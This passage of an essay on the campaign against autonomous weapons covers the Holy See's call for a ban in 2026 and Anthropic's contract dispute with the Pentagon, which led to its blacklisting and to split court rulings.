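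The Holy See then submitted a paper to the conference in November, asking for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets (InfoVaticana, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). The Campaign wants the same ban. On the day the conference opened, Crossmap News' *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules* (2026) described the Pope, the UN chief and advocacy groups as together framing the issue as an "existential debate" over whether robots can be allowed to kill.

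The word "robots" in that summary is the journalist's. It is a convenient way to put a pope, a diplomat and a coalition of campaigners in the same sentence, so readers can see that the three want the same thing. The imagery may do no more than that for such an alliance. Each member already had a reason to want the shared goal, and their combined appeal didn't persuade the two governments that struck "negotiate" from the text.

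### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most powerful resistance to autonomous weapons in 2026 came from Anthropic, a supplier to the US military. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's contracts ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company had built safeguards against both uses into the models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes Amodei's main objection to the weapons, that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

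Amodei, who is not a disarmament campaigner, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He was proud that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Claude has also supplied document summaries to Maven, the targeting software used in the Iran war. Anthropic's position has the same gap as the treaty the Campaign wants, because both allow software that recommends targets to a person.

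Their reasons also differ. The Campaign wants a permanent ban on weapons that target people, but an objection based on reliability lasts only until the systems become reliable. AI is improving quickly. Rosert and Sauer gave campaigners a similar warning about the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded in March by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts have split. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, and the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down mid-operation.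 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

An AI company that talks a great deal about safety refused to help build autonomous weapons and lost its place as a military supplier. The dispute was over contract terms, not a slogan or a film, and half of it concerned surveillance. A company that had never heard of the Campaign could have had the same dispute. The case therefore gives less support than it seems to for the warning Aguirre received from some people, that opposing these weapons would alienate the military.

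Anthropic's supporters had practical reasons too. More than 100 Google employees asked their company's chief scientist for similar limits on the military's use of its Gemini models, Fortune reports. In October, 17 former officials from both parties backed a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Their support fits Aguirre's remark that the American security establishment isn't of one mind, but someone could share their concern about contractors and still want more autonomous weapons.

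The imagery may have had one indirect effect on the dispute. During the negotiations, the Pentagon demanded the removal of a restriction on autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Yet its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the military did not want to use AI to develop them, the German broadcaster DW reported. Officials evidently thought it would look bad to want such weapons, and thirteen years of campaigning against "killer robots" could be part of the reason. Carpenter's 2013 survey suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most Americans with an opinion already disliked the idea when the Campaign had barely begun.
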